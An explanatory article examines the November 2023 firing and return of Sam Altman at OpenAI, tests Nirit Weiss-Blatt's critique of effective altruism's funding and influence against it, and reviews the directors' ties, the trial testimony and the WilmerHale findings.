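# Nirit Weiss-Blatt's reading of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

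## The firing and return of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman had an agreement to return, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. Two of those four had worked in effective altruism, a movement that, among other causes, funds research into whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. The crisis became part of a longer argument over the movement's influence on AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and one of the movement's most persistent critics, regards fear of extinction from AI as the product of a well-funded campaign. Whether her view fits the crisis depends on who held power at OpenAI and how they used it.

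### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and they did not want a single profit-seeking company to own it. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published during the crisis, recounted that they considered a government project, which they thought had no chance, and a venture-backed startup. They settled on a charity and set out to raise $1 billion, which turned out to be far too little for the computing power they needed.

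In March 2019 the charity therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of their stake, 100 times for the first round of investors, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. All investors and employees signed an agreement that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The Charter sets out OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

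The legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) traced OpenAI's chain of control in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*. The charity owned and controlled a small management company, which ran two other entities. One was the partnership in which employees and outside investors held their shares. The other was a subsidiary in which the partnership held a majority stake and Microsoft a minority. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in a business whose manager answered to the charity's board. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

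In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and large investors often take seats themselves. OpenAI's directors served a charity, which has no shareholders, and owed their legal duties to it and its purposes. Nobody outside the board could remove them unless a court or state regulator stepped in, but the bylaws let a majority of directors remove any colleague by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explained that the directors also had the right to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which mattered to Microsoft because its licence covered only technology from before that point. Karen Brenner, a specialist in law and business, told Fortune (2023) that the board could "essentially take decisions unilaterally".

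A survey in the Harvard Law Review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls this "outsized discretion", which OpenAI deliberately gave its board to counter the pressure for profit. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing for the new board, but still found that the old board had acted "within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The charity still has final authority, though in a different form. Since October 2025 it has been the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors of a public benefit corporation and holds 26% of its shares, compared with Microsoft's roughly 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

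### Six directors and four votes

The board had eight members in March 2019, five of them from outside the company. By November 2023 it had six. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman left in March 2023, and two other outside directors, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, also left that year. Nobody replaced them. Three employees and three independent directors remained, and Platformer judged that the board had "arguably skewed away" from corporate interests.

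| Director on 17 November 2023 | Position | Part in the removal | On the board after the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his post and his seat | No (returned in March 2024) |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Lost the chair and his seat | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Voted for it | Yes |
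| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | No |
| Helen Toner | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Voted for it | No |

Platformer connects two of the directors, Toner and McCauley, with effective altruism. The board had six members, so a majority took four votes, and the three independent directors could not fire Altman without an insider's vote. Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, gave them the fourth vote.

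### The five days

The directors voted on Thursday 16 November to fire Altman, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI (2023) announced the decision on its website on Friday. The board said that a "deliberative review process" had led it to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in doing its job, but it gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an employee; he quit within hours.

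Fortune, citing Axios, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. His first public response was a short, cautious post in which he promised to stand by the partnership with OpenAI and by "Mira and the team", without mentioning Altman.

Talks about Altman's return took up the weekend. He came back to OpenAI's offices on Sunday 19 November to negotiate, but that night the directors turned him down. They appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati, who had been interim chief executive for two days. In response, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team", and said he looked forward to working with Shear. Microsoft also promised a job to any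 OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. It would gain OpenAI's people if the board held firm and keep its partner if the board gave in.

That promise made the staff's next step much less risky for them. On Monday 20 November employees circulated a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reversed the firing. They told the directors "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI". The letter had a little over 500 signatures when Fortune (2023) quoted it. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, about 97%, according to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other accounts give 745. Nobody can know how many would have left, but a person close to the negotiations told the Financial Times that the directors were prepared to test the threat. Many of the signatories also had a financial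 stake in the outcome, as they held shares in a business worth $80 billion to $90 billion. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz think the protest "may have meant more" had that not been so.

Three days after helping to remove Altman, Sutskever apologised on social media for his part in it and signed the letter calling on the board, himself included, to resign. His reversal severely embarrassed the other directors, but it did not settle the matter legally, because the board had four members once Altman and Brockman were gone, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote him.

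The three directors had almost no support outside the boardroom. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were working for Altman's return, and some were looking into legal action against the directors. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit less than a day into the job. The Irish Times reported that customers were contacting rival developers such as Anthropic and Cohere, and the rivals were approaching OpenAI's researchers. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the whole executive team would otherwise walk out.

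The two sides reached agreement late on Tuesday 21 November. It was already Wednesday on the American east coast, so some accounts date Altman's return to the 21st and others to the 22nd. Gordon (2023) reported the news for Fortune in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* shortly before two in the morning, east coast time. Sutskever voted for Altman's return, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, which covered a trial in May 2026 at which he gave evidence. Altman became chief executive again but did not regain his seat on the board. Two newcomers joined D'Angelo on the board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had fired Altman to keep a seat, as Capital Brief noted in *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO*.

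About a week later, Altman and Taylor confirmed the terms in messages to the staff. Murati went back to her old job and Brockman returned to the company. Microsoft, which had no board seat when the crisis began, gained a nonvoting observer. Taylor also promised an independent review, which WilmerHale carried out. When the review ended in March 2024, Altman rejoined the board with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart.

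### Effective altruism and existential risk

Effective altruism is a philosophy and a social movement whose followers try to do the most good they can with the resources they have. They compare causes by how many lives a problem affects, how much good an extra dollar would do and whether other donors have overlooked it. This leads many of them to support malaria nets or farm animal welfare. Part of the movement instead prioritizes risks from advanced AI, and its groups were funding research on those risks well before ChatGPT made them a public concern. The main funder of effective-altruist causes is Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, back it with their fortune.

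An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war or plague that killed hundreds of millions of people would not count if civilisation recovered. People who prioritise existential risks usually reason that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, so even slightly reducing its probability could be worth more than a large, certain benefit to people alive now. With AI, they fear that a system more capable than its makers will pursue goals its makers did not intend, and that they will be unable to stop it. People outside effective altruism could take this seriously too. OpenAI listed "machines pursuing goals misspecified by their operator" among its worries when it announced its new company in 2019. The x-risk movement, meaning the people, groups and funders who work to reduce existential risk from AI, overlaps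 with effective altruism, but many people belong to only one.

By November 2023 effective altruism had a bad name with much of the public because of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He was the movement's most famous adherent, and he presented his business as a way to get rich fast in order to give the money away. Prominent effective altruists had long recommended a similar plan, in which people pursued lucrative careers and made large donations. FTX collapsed in November 2022, with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing. On 2 November 2023, fifteen days before OpenAI's announcement, a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The verdict hurt the movement more than an ordinary donor's crime would have, because it invited the charge that the philosophy had encouraged him, since someone who believes that his profits will save lives can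 use that belief to justify wrongdoing. Platformer, which was broadly sympathetic to the movement's concern about AI, conceded that effective altruism taken to such an extreme "can create harmful incentives".

### Nirit Weiss-Blatt

Weiss-Blatt was writing about technology and its critics before the crisis. Her book, *The Techlash and Tech Crisis Communication*, covers the backlash against large technology companies and how they defend themselves. She writes a newsletter, "AI Panic", and contributes essays to Techdirt, a website on technology and policy. "AI Panic" is also her term for public alarm about AI that she considers exaggerated and largely organised and funded. In much of her work, she looks up who pays the people raising the alarm and what they have said elsewhere. For example, Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, objected that a documentary had presented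 the technology critic Tristan Harris as a moderate voice. She pointed out that Harris's organisation had taken $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with existential risk.

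## What Weiss-Blatt said about the crisis

Weiss-Blatt wrote three essays for Techdirt between the crisis and the end of 2024, and none of them mentions the firing. She published nothing there between 26 April and 22 December 2023, a period that includes the crisis. There is no known press quotation, podcast or dated social media post in which she judges the firing, Altman's return or the directors' conduct. She may well have commented in her newsletter or on X, where she posts as @DrTechlash, but readers have to infer her view of the crisis from what she wrote at other times about the same people and funding.

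### Altman and Sutskever in her writing

Weiss-Blatt classed Altman as a doomer seven months before the firing. In a 14 April entry on the blog where she posted *7 Ways AI Media Coverage is Failing Us* (Weiss-Blatt, 2023), she listed "AI Doomers" whom the mass media promote. She put Altman first, ahead of Tristan Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. She took her nickname for Altman from his description of the worst case for AI, "lights out for all of us".

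She explained the label a year later in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a paper with two policy analysts (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024). They collected Altman's warnings from 2023, including his signature on a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They regard these warnings as advertising, since a company that says its product is dangerous is also saying it is powerful. Weiss-Blatt calls this "AI Panic Marketing". She distinguishes it from "Panic-as-a-Business", the attitude she finds in effective altruism, whose institutions say that a superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity and that all resources should go into preventing it.

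In the same paper, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues cite an announcement by Sutskever as another case of extreme rhetoric with a commercial motive. In July 2023, he and his colleague Jan Leike announced a "Superalignment" team at OpenAI to work on controlling AI far more capable than people. They warned that such AI could lead to human extinction, and the company promised the team 20% of its computing power. Four months later, Sutskever voted to remove Altman. The paper, published six months after the vote, does not mention it.

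These passages make it harder to read her view as a story of doomers overthrowing a builder of AI. Under her classification, Altman was also a doomer, and Sutskever's warnings, like Altman's, counted as marketing. At most, her scheme would allow for a quarrel between people who used fear of AI to sell it and people who took donations to prevent it. Even that division is imperfect, because she and her co-authors put the AI developer Anthropic in the marketing group while describing its culture as effective altruist.

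### From donations to a vote on the board

Weiss-Blatt came closest to discussing the crisis in *2023*, her recap of the year, which Techdirt published a month after Altman's return. She wrote that concern with existential risk, backed by effective altruism, "took over the AI industry", along with media coverage and regulation. Her many media examples included two open letters and a TIME cover about the end of humanity. For regulation, she cited campaigners who had addressed the US Senate's AI forum and the House of Lords, and reporting on the AI policies of Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak.

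Weiss-Blatt writes much less about the industry. She mentions that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, but she names no company that the movement took over. She refers to OpenAI as the maker of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Many readers in December 2023 would have thought of OpenAI's board when they read that sentence, and Weiss-Blatt may have been thinking of it too, but she does not say so.

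The recap does contain one remark from the week of the crisis. On 24 November, the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that effective altruism had become "cultish", and that he would gladly pay to save lives in Africa but not to have "techies" worry about AI. Weiss-Blatt quoted him under a heading in which she predicted a backlash in 2024. Neither the passage she quoted nor her comment on it refers to OpenAI.

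Her wider argument can still supply an explanation of the firing. It takes five steps, and she states the early ones much more clearly than the late ones:

1. **A few donors built the field.** She states this outright. By her count in the December 2023 recap, effective-altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Most came from Open Philanthropy, and the rest from smaller funds, including one at Bankman-Fried's FTX. The sum leaves out work on nearer problems such as job losses and disinformation.
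2. **The money trained people.** She states this too. The 2024 paper describes a "pipeline of talent" that Open Philanthropy paid for through scholarships, research grants, prizes and think tanks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives a similar account, in which wealthy donors' grants led people into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government.
3. **People with these views sought positions of influence.** She says this mainly about governments. About companies she lets someone else speak: in Techdirt's *2024*, her recap of the following year, she quotes a report that accuses the AI safety movement of trying to gain influence in corporations and of favouring people who share its worries for jobs.
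4. **Some of them reached OpenAI's board.** This is an inference. Toner and McCauley did have ties to the movement, but her essays do not discuss them.
5. **They used their votes to advance the movement's aims.** This is also an inference, and the whole explanation depends on it.

The argument is strongest if it doesn't assume secret instructions. A funder that spends years selecting and training people who believe AI could end humanity does not have to tell a director how to vote. A director with that belief may already be more willing than an ordinary businessperson to sacrifice a company's value over a loss of trust in its chief executive. This is plausible but hard to test, because a director without that belief might also fire a chief executive for lack of candour. Only evidence about the directors' actual reasons could show whether the belief influenced their decision.

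Other people did accuse the movement directly. Khosla, in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, attacked the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* blamed the firing on an ideology that all the directors behind it seemed to share to some degree. On the movement's own Effective Altruism Forum, a participant in *Sam Altman Open AI discussion thread* wrote that the movement had given Altman money and credibility "in exchange for a board seat" and then attacked him by surprise. Weiss-Blatt might have reached the same conclusions, but she did not make these statements herself.

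### The public face and the core

In April 2024 Weiss-Blatt made the more serious accusation that effective altruism had deceived people about its purpose. Her Techdirt essay, *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, relies on a dissertation by Mollie Gleiberman of the University of Antwerp. Gleiberman distinguishes a "public-facing" movement, which talks about global poverty, from a "core" whose priority is existential risk from AI. Both use the same vocabulary, but a newcomer who hears about "doing good" thinks of malaria nets, while a committed member may think of preventing extinction. Gleiberman calls this "strategic ambiguity" and argues that global poverty, the respectable cause, gives credibility to AI risk, the stranger one, as recruits move from the first to the second.

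Most of Weiss-Blatt's evidence is old posts from the movement's forums, and some of it is damaging. In 2011 an influential member advised that a new careers organisation, later called 80,000 Hours, should talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it drew attention and people to "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, agreed that members should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

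In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, published a funnel-shaped recruitment model and said that getting a few people all the way through was more important than moving everyone to the next stage. Some members were uneasy about this. Jan Kulveit was glad to find that the core cared most about the far future, but wrote that the movement's way of communicating somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

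Weiss-Blatt concludes that the founders planned "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Her quotations support the narrower but still embarrassing claim that several influential people ranked AI above poverty early on and thought poverty would attract more people. Yudkowsky is not among the four founders of the Centre for Effective Altruism whom she names, but Will MacAskill is. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animal suffering and were often convinced later by the arguments about existential risk, which could describe deliberate deception or equally people changing their minds.

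By Weiss-Blatt's own account, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority in 2016, and 80,000 Hours declared existential risk from AI the world's most pressing problem. A donor who joined the movement in 2012 may fairly complain of not being told, but by November 2023 anyone who looked it up could learn what its leaders thought about AI.

The accusation matters for the crisis because it affects how to read a denial by OpenAI. The Daily Beast reported that when the technology site VentureBeat asked about the directors' links to the movement, an OpenAI spokesman replied that none of them were effective altruists. Weiss-Blatt's essay does not discuss this reply, but her argument suggests she might see it as another public face of the movement. If the movement's public label is a poor guide to its members' real priorities, a director could truthfully reject the label and still share the core's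 view of AI.

That is a good reason not to take the denial at face value, but her argument does not fit the case very well. In her essay, the movement hides AI risk behind charity, whereas OpenAI had been talking about the dangers of AI for years. The denial also came from the company, so it is weak evidence that the movement was deceiving anyone. Members of the movement contradicted it in public. One participant in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, named two of the four remaining directors as having ties to effective altruism. Another, in *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle*, described the two who were leaving as "both senior EAs". These posts are much better evidence against the spokesman than a theory of double meanings. The theory is also risky, because someone who counts both an admission and a denial as signs of membership can never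 find out that a director did not belong.

No detailed answer to the charge of deception has come to light from a leading effective altruist, but Weiss-Blatt's own essay contains part of a defence. She quotes a 2019 guide from EA Hub, a website for local organisers, which acknowledged that many leaders cared most about the long-term future and about building the community. The guide warned that mentioning only the popular causes "might be misleading", and told members to bring up a wide range of issues so that nobody would feel tricked. Weiss-Blatt treats this as advice on avoiding the *appearance* of a bait and switch, but an organisation that wanted to stop a real one would write roughly the same thing. Still, the need for such a guide seven years after the movement's launch suggests that newcomers' complaints had some basis.

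Weiss-Blatt is similarly uncharitable to Oliver Habryka, who helps decide the movement's grants. Habryka argued that effective altruism should not work only on the long-term future, because it had made "implicit promises" to the outside world. She takes this as concern for public perception, but a person can also keep a promise out of a sense of obligation.

### What the funding totals can show

Weiss-Blatt's figure for the money behind AI risk more than tripled in a year. In December 2023 she put it at half a billion dollars. She later explained on X, in a post that the link collection *Test Information Space* preserves without a date, that this figure and another of $883 million had both left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Including that money raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. Her Techdirt recap of December 2024 gave $1.6 billion.

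An endnote to that recap explains much of the growth. Weiss-Blatt had previously treated the Future of Life Institute as a $2.4 million organisation and now counted it as a $674 million one. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given the institute Shiba Inu tokens, another cryptocurrency, which it turned into $665 million. She also raised her figure for Open Philanthropy's grants from $735 million to about $780 million.

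| Part of the $1.6 billion | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | $674 million | 42% |
| Open Philanthropy's grants | about $780 million | 49% |
| Everything else | about $146 million | 9% |

The institute's $674 million is about 42% of the $1.6 billion total, and almost all of it came from Buterin's gift. Two sources account for about nine-tenths of the total, which supports Weiss-Blatt's description of the field as "top down", at least in its finances. The total is less useful as a measure of influence, because the institute's $674 million reflects how large it had become, not how much it had spent on persuading anyone by November 2023. It is also debatable whether Buterin's gift counts as effective-altruist money, because the x-risk movement is wider than effective altruism. Weiss-Blatt defines effective altruism broadly, and her 2024 paper lists Musk among its leading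 donors.

Her totals have since entered political debate. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, an article for Fortune, that Donald Trump's AI adviser David Sacks cited her research when he claimed that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog about effective altruism, replied that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt made out, and that rich people's belief in a risk was no argument against it. Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work on managing them. Adelstein is right that the source of the money cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, but it is reasonable to ask who paid for what when the issue is control of a board.

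The field-wide totals are a poor guide to influence over OpenAI's board. Microsoft's investment was about eight times Weiss-Blatt's largest figure, but neither that investment nor Buterin's tokens had secured a seat. Open Philanthropy obtained one by supporting OpenAI while it was still a nonprofit, and the seat later went to Toner, according to a passage from Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reproduced in *Tasha McCauley*. The terms and timing of that support mattered far more than the amount, so Microsoft's larger spending is not a reason to dismiss Weiss-Blatt's suspicions either. Alexander did not know how McCauley had got her seat, so the known funding can be linked to only one of the four votes against Altman.

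## Did the directors' ties to effective altruism explain the firing?

The firing needed all four votes, and Sutskever and D'Angelo had little in common with effective altruism beyond a worry about AI. Ideology can explain the firing only if that worry alone was enough to make them vote for it, or if Toner and McCauley persuaded them to.

### The four directors' connections

The movement gained a seat on OpenAI's board through a grant. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $30 million for OpenAI over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, became an OpenAI director. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response. It wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", above all the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky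 planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. By early 2018 OpenAI listed him as one of four directors.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. The Amodeis later left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. OpenAI's lawyers brought up the family connection eight years after the disclosure.

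Toner took over Karnofsky's seat in 2021. McCauley had joined the board in November 2018.

| Director | Work for the movement | Relevant board seats | Financial link | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Formerly at Open Philanthropy | Centre for the Governance of AI | Open Philanthropy gave her Georgetown centre nearly $100 million | Researches AI policy; spoke at effective-altruist conferences |
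| Tasha McCauley | None known | Effective Ventures UK; Centre for the Governance of AI | None known | Testified that the stakes for AI safety were rising |
| Adam D'Angelo | None known | Asana, a software company Moskovitz co-founded | Business tie to Moskovitz | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk |
| Ilya Sutskever | None known | None known | None known | Co-led OpenAI's superalignment team |

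The Daily Beast compiled most of Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism. McCauley had the most formal ones. She sat with MacAskill on the board of Effective Ventures UK, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism. She and Toner were also both directors of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The Daily Beast went further than its evidence when it guessed that Toner had "likely directed a large part" of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk. It relied on a profile that credits her with helping the funder expand its total grants, across all causes, from $10 million to over $200 million a year.

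D'Angelo's seat on Asana's board shows that he knew the movement's biggest donor, which is unsurprising because both men worked at Facebook in its early years. His signature on the extinction statement is equally weak evidence of a faction, because Altman signed it too. Fortune (2023) could not tell whether Sutskever belonged to the movement. The Daily Beast cited his beliefs and an anecdote from The Atlantic that he had burned a wooden effigy representing an "unaligned" AI. Sutskever clearly took the danger of AI seriously, but neither detail ties him to effective altruism.

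OpenAI's denial to VentureBeat that any director was an effective altruist is therefore defensible for D'Angelo and Sutskever but very hard to accept for McCauley. Gizmodo quoted the denial and said in the same article that most of the directors had ties to the movement. The spokesman made the denial in the week of the firing, when OpenAI's executives were already worried about being associated with effective altruism, so it may be better evidence of the company's image problem than of its directors' beliefs.

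### The case for ideology

The Daily Beast's opinion piece argued that the directors removed Altman as a heretic because he was speeding the arrival of AI that they thought could wipe out humanity. Its evidence included their choice of successor, Emmett Shear, who had said in September 2023 that he would cut the pace of AI development from "a 10 to a two". The piece also concluded that the complaint about Altman's candour was a pretext, because an OpenAI executive had said the firing was "not made in response to malfeasance".

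That last point relies on half of a sentence by the executive, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, who also ruled out OpenAI's safety practices as a cause and blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. When Shear took the job, he wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. He could have been protecting the people who had just hired him, but his own opinions are not evidence of why they fired Altman.

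Better evidence for the charge emerged in October 2025, when Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, executives told the directors after the firing that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. She later said she was answering a company lawyer who had said the directors had a legal duty to keep the business from falling apart. Her reply was at least arguable under OpenAI's Charter. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong that week.

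Sutskever also described a proposal to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Toner told the other directors about it on the weekend after the firing, and they held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" with the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

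The merger talks with Anthropic are roughly what one would expect if Toner and her colleagues had wanted to give control of OpenAI to people closer to effective altruism. But the directors were also looking for someone to run a company whose leadership they had just removed, and Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI well. Sutskever did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had approached the other first, and he gave no sign that anyone had planned a merger before the firing. Without such a plan, the talks are evidence of whom the directors trusted after firing Altman, but only indirect evidence of why they fired him.

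### The case for a breakdown in trust

Sutskever's own reasons were older and had little to do with Anthropic. He testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of 2023 gave him that majority. After he raised his concerns with the three independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo that opened by charging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire him. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

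The complaint that led to the firing came from OpenAI's chief scientist, and the request for evidence probably came from the chief executive of Quora. This is evidence against the view that the two directors with ties to effective altruism led the others.

The memo is weaker as proof that Altman lied. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. But the directors had the memo when they voted, and they could have been sincere even if they relied too much on one executive's account.

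His financial interests also gave him some reason to be kind to Altman and hard on Toner. He still owned a stake in OpenAI, which had risen in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. The accusations against Altman are more believable because he confirmed them anyway, but his recollection of Toner's enthusiasm for Anthropic deserves slightly more caution.

In May 2024, long before the trial, Toner told a podcast that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and she rejected the rumour that a technical breakthrough had frightened them. Two years later she gave the same explanation in video testimony, saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that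 involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

McCauley told the jury much the same. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she described "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour, and said others in the company had begun to copy his dishonest style. Toner and McCauley have an obvious reason to prefer this account, since it presents them as conscientious directors rather than fanatics, so their word alone would be weak evidence for it.

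Other witnesses had different interests. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She now runs a competing AI company, but she wanted Altman reinstated in 2023 and still criticised the directors for a process that could not "be trusted", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who followed the trial for The Verge. Shivon Zilis, who had left the board before the firing, said the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about not hearing of ChatGPT's release. Zilis has four children with Musk and is not neutral, but her testimony suggests that the complaint was not limited to directors with ties to effective altruism.

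Altman disputed this portrayal and told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with him and OpenAI against Musk. The jury ruled on Musk's claims, however, and did not decide whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023.

WilmerHale, the other side's law firm, had reached a similar explanation by March 2024, after examining more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews. In the published summary, the firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the old board. It said the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him answer their concerns.

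OpenAI has never published the full report, and Zilis complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened. The summary suited a company that did not want customers to think its products were unsafe. But the new board had no reason to help Toner and McCauley, and it agreed with them about the cause of the firing. Still, neither side stood to gain from saying that a dispute over human extinction had nearly destroyed the company.

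### Lies about safety

Keach Hagey's 2025 account of the complaints is the most detailed, but two summaries of it disagree about whether safety concerns contributed to the firing. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the firing had nothing to do with effective altruism or existential risk and resulted from ordinary misconduct by a chief executive. Mowshowitz is a blogger who is very worried about extinction from AI, so he has a stake in clearing people who share that worry. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a short news summary, said that safety concerns had partly motivated the board.

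They can disagree because several of the alleged deceptions were about safety checks. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three disputed enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing the model in India without the safety board's approval, and neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned this during a six-hour board meeting. An independent director heard about it afterwards in a hallway. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian test among the red flags that led to the firing.

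Murati described a third case under oath, in which Altman told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. Sutskever made the same accusation about GPT-4 Turbo in his memo, but admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

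Other complaints were not particularly about safety. In 2023 the directors learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's startup fund. Executives first explained his ownership as a temporary tax arrangement. He took no fees or profits from the fund, according to TBPN Digest, but he had not told the board that he owned it.

A director could object to any of this without fearing that AI would cause human extinction. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert on charities, testified that a board could not accept a false claim that a model needed no safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. He relied on facts that Musk's side had asked him to assume. Still, his general point is sound, because OpenAI's mission included safety and its directors could not oversee what their chief executive misreported.

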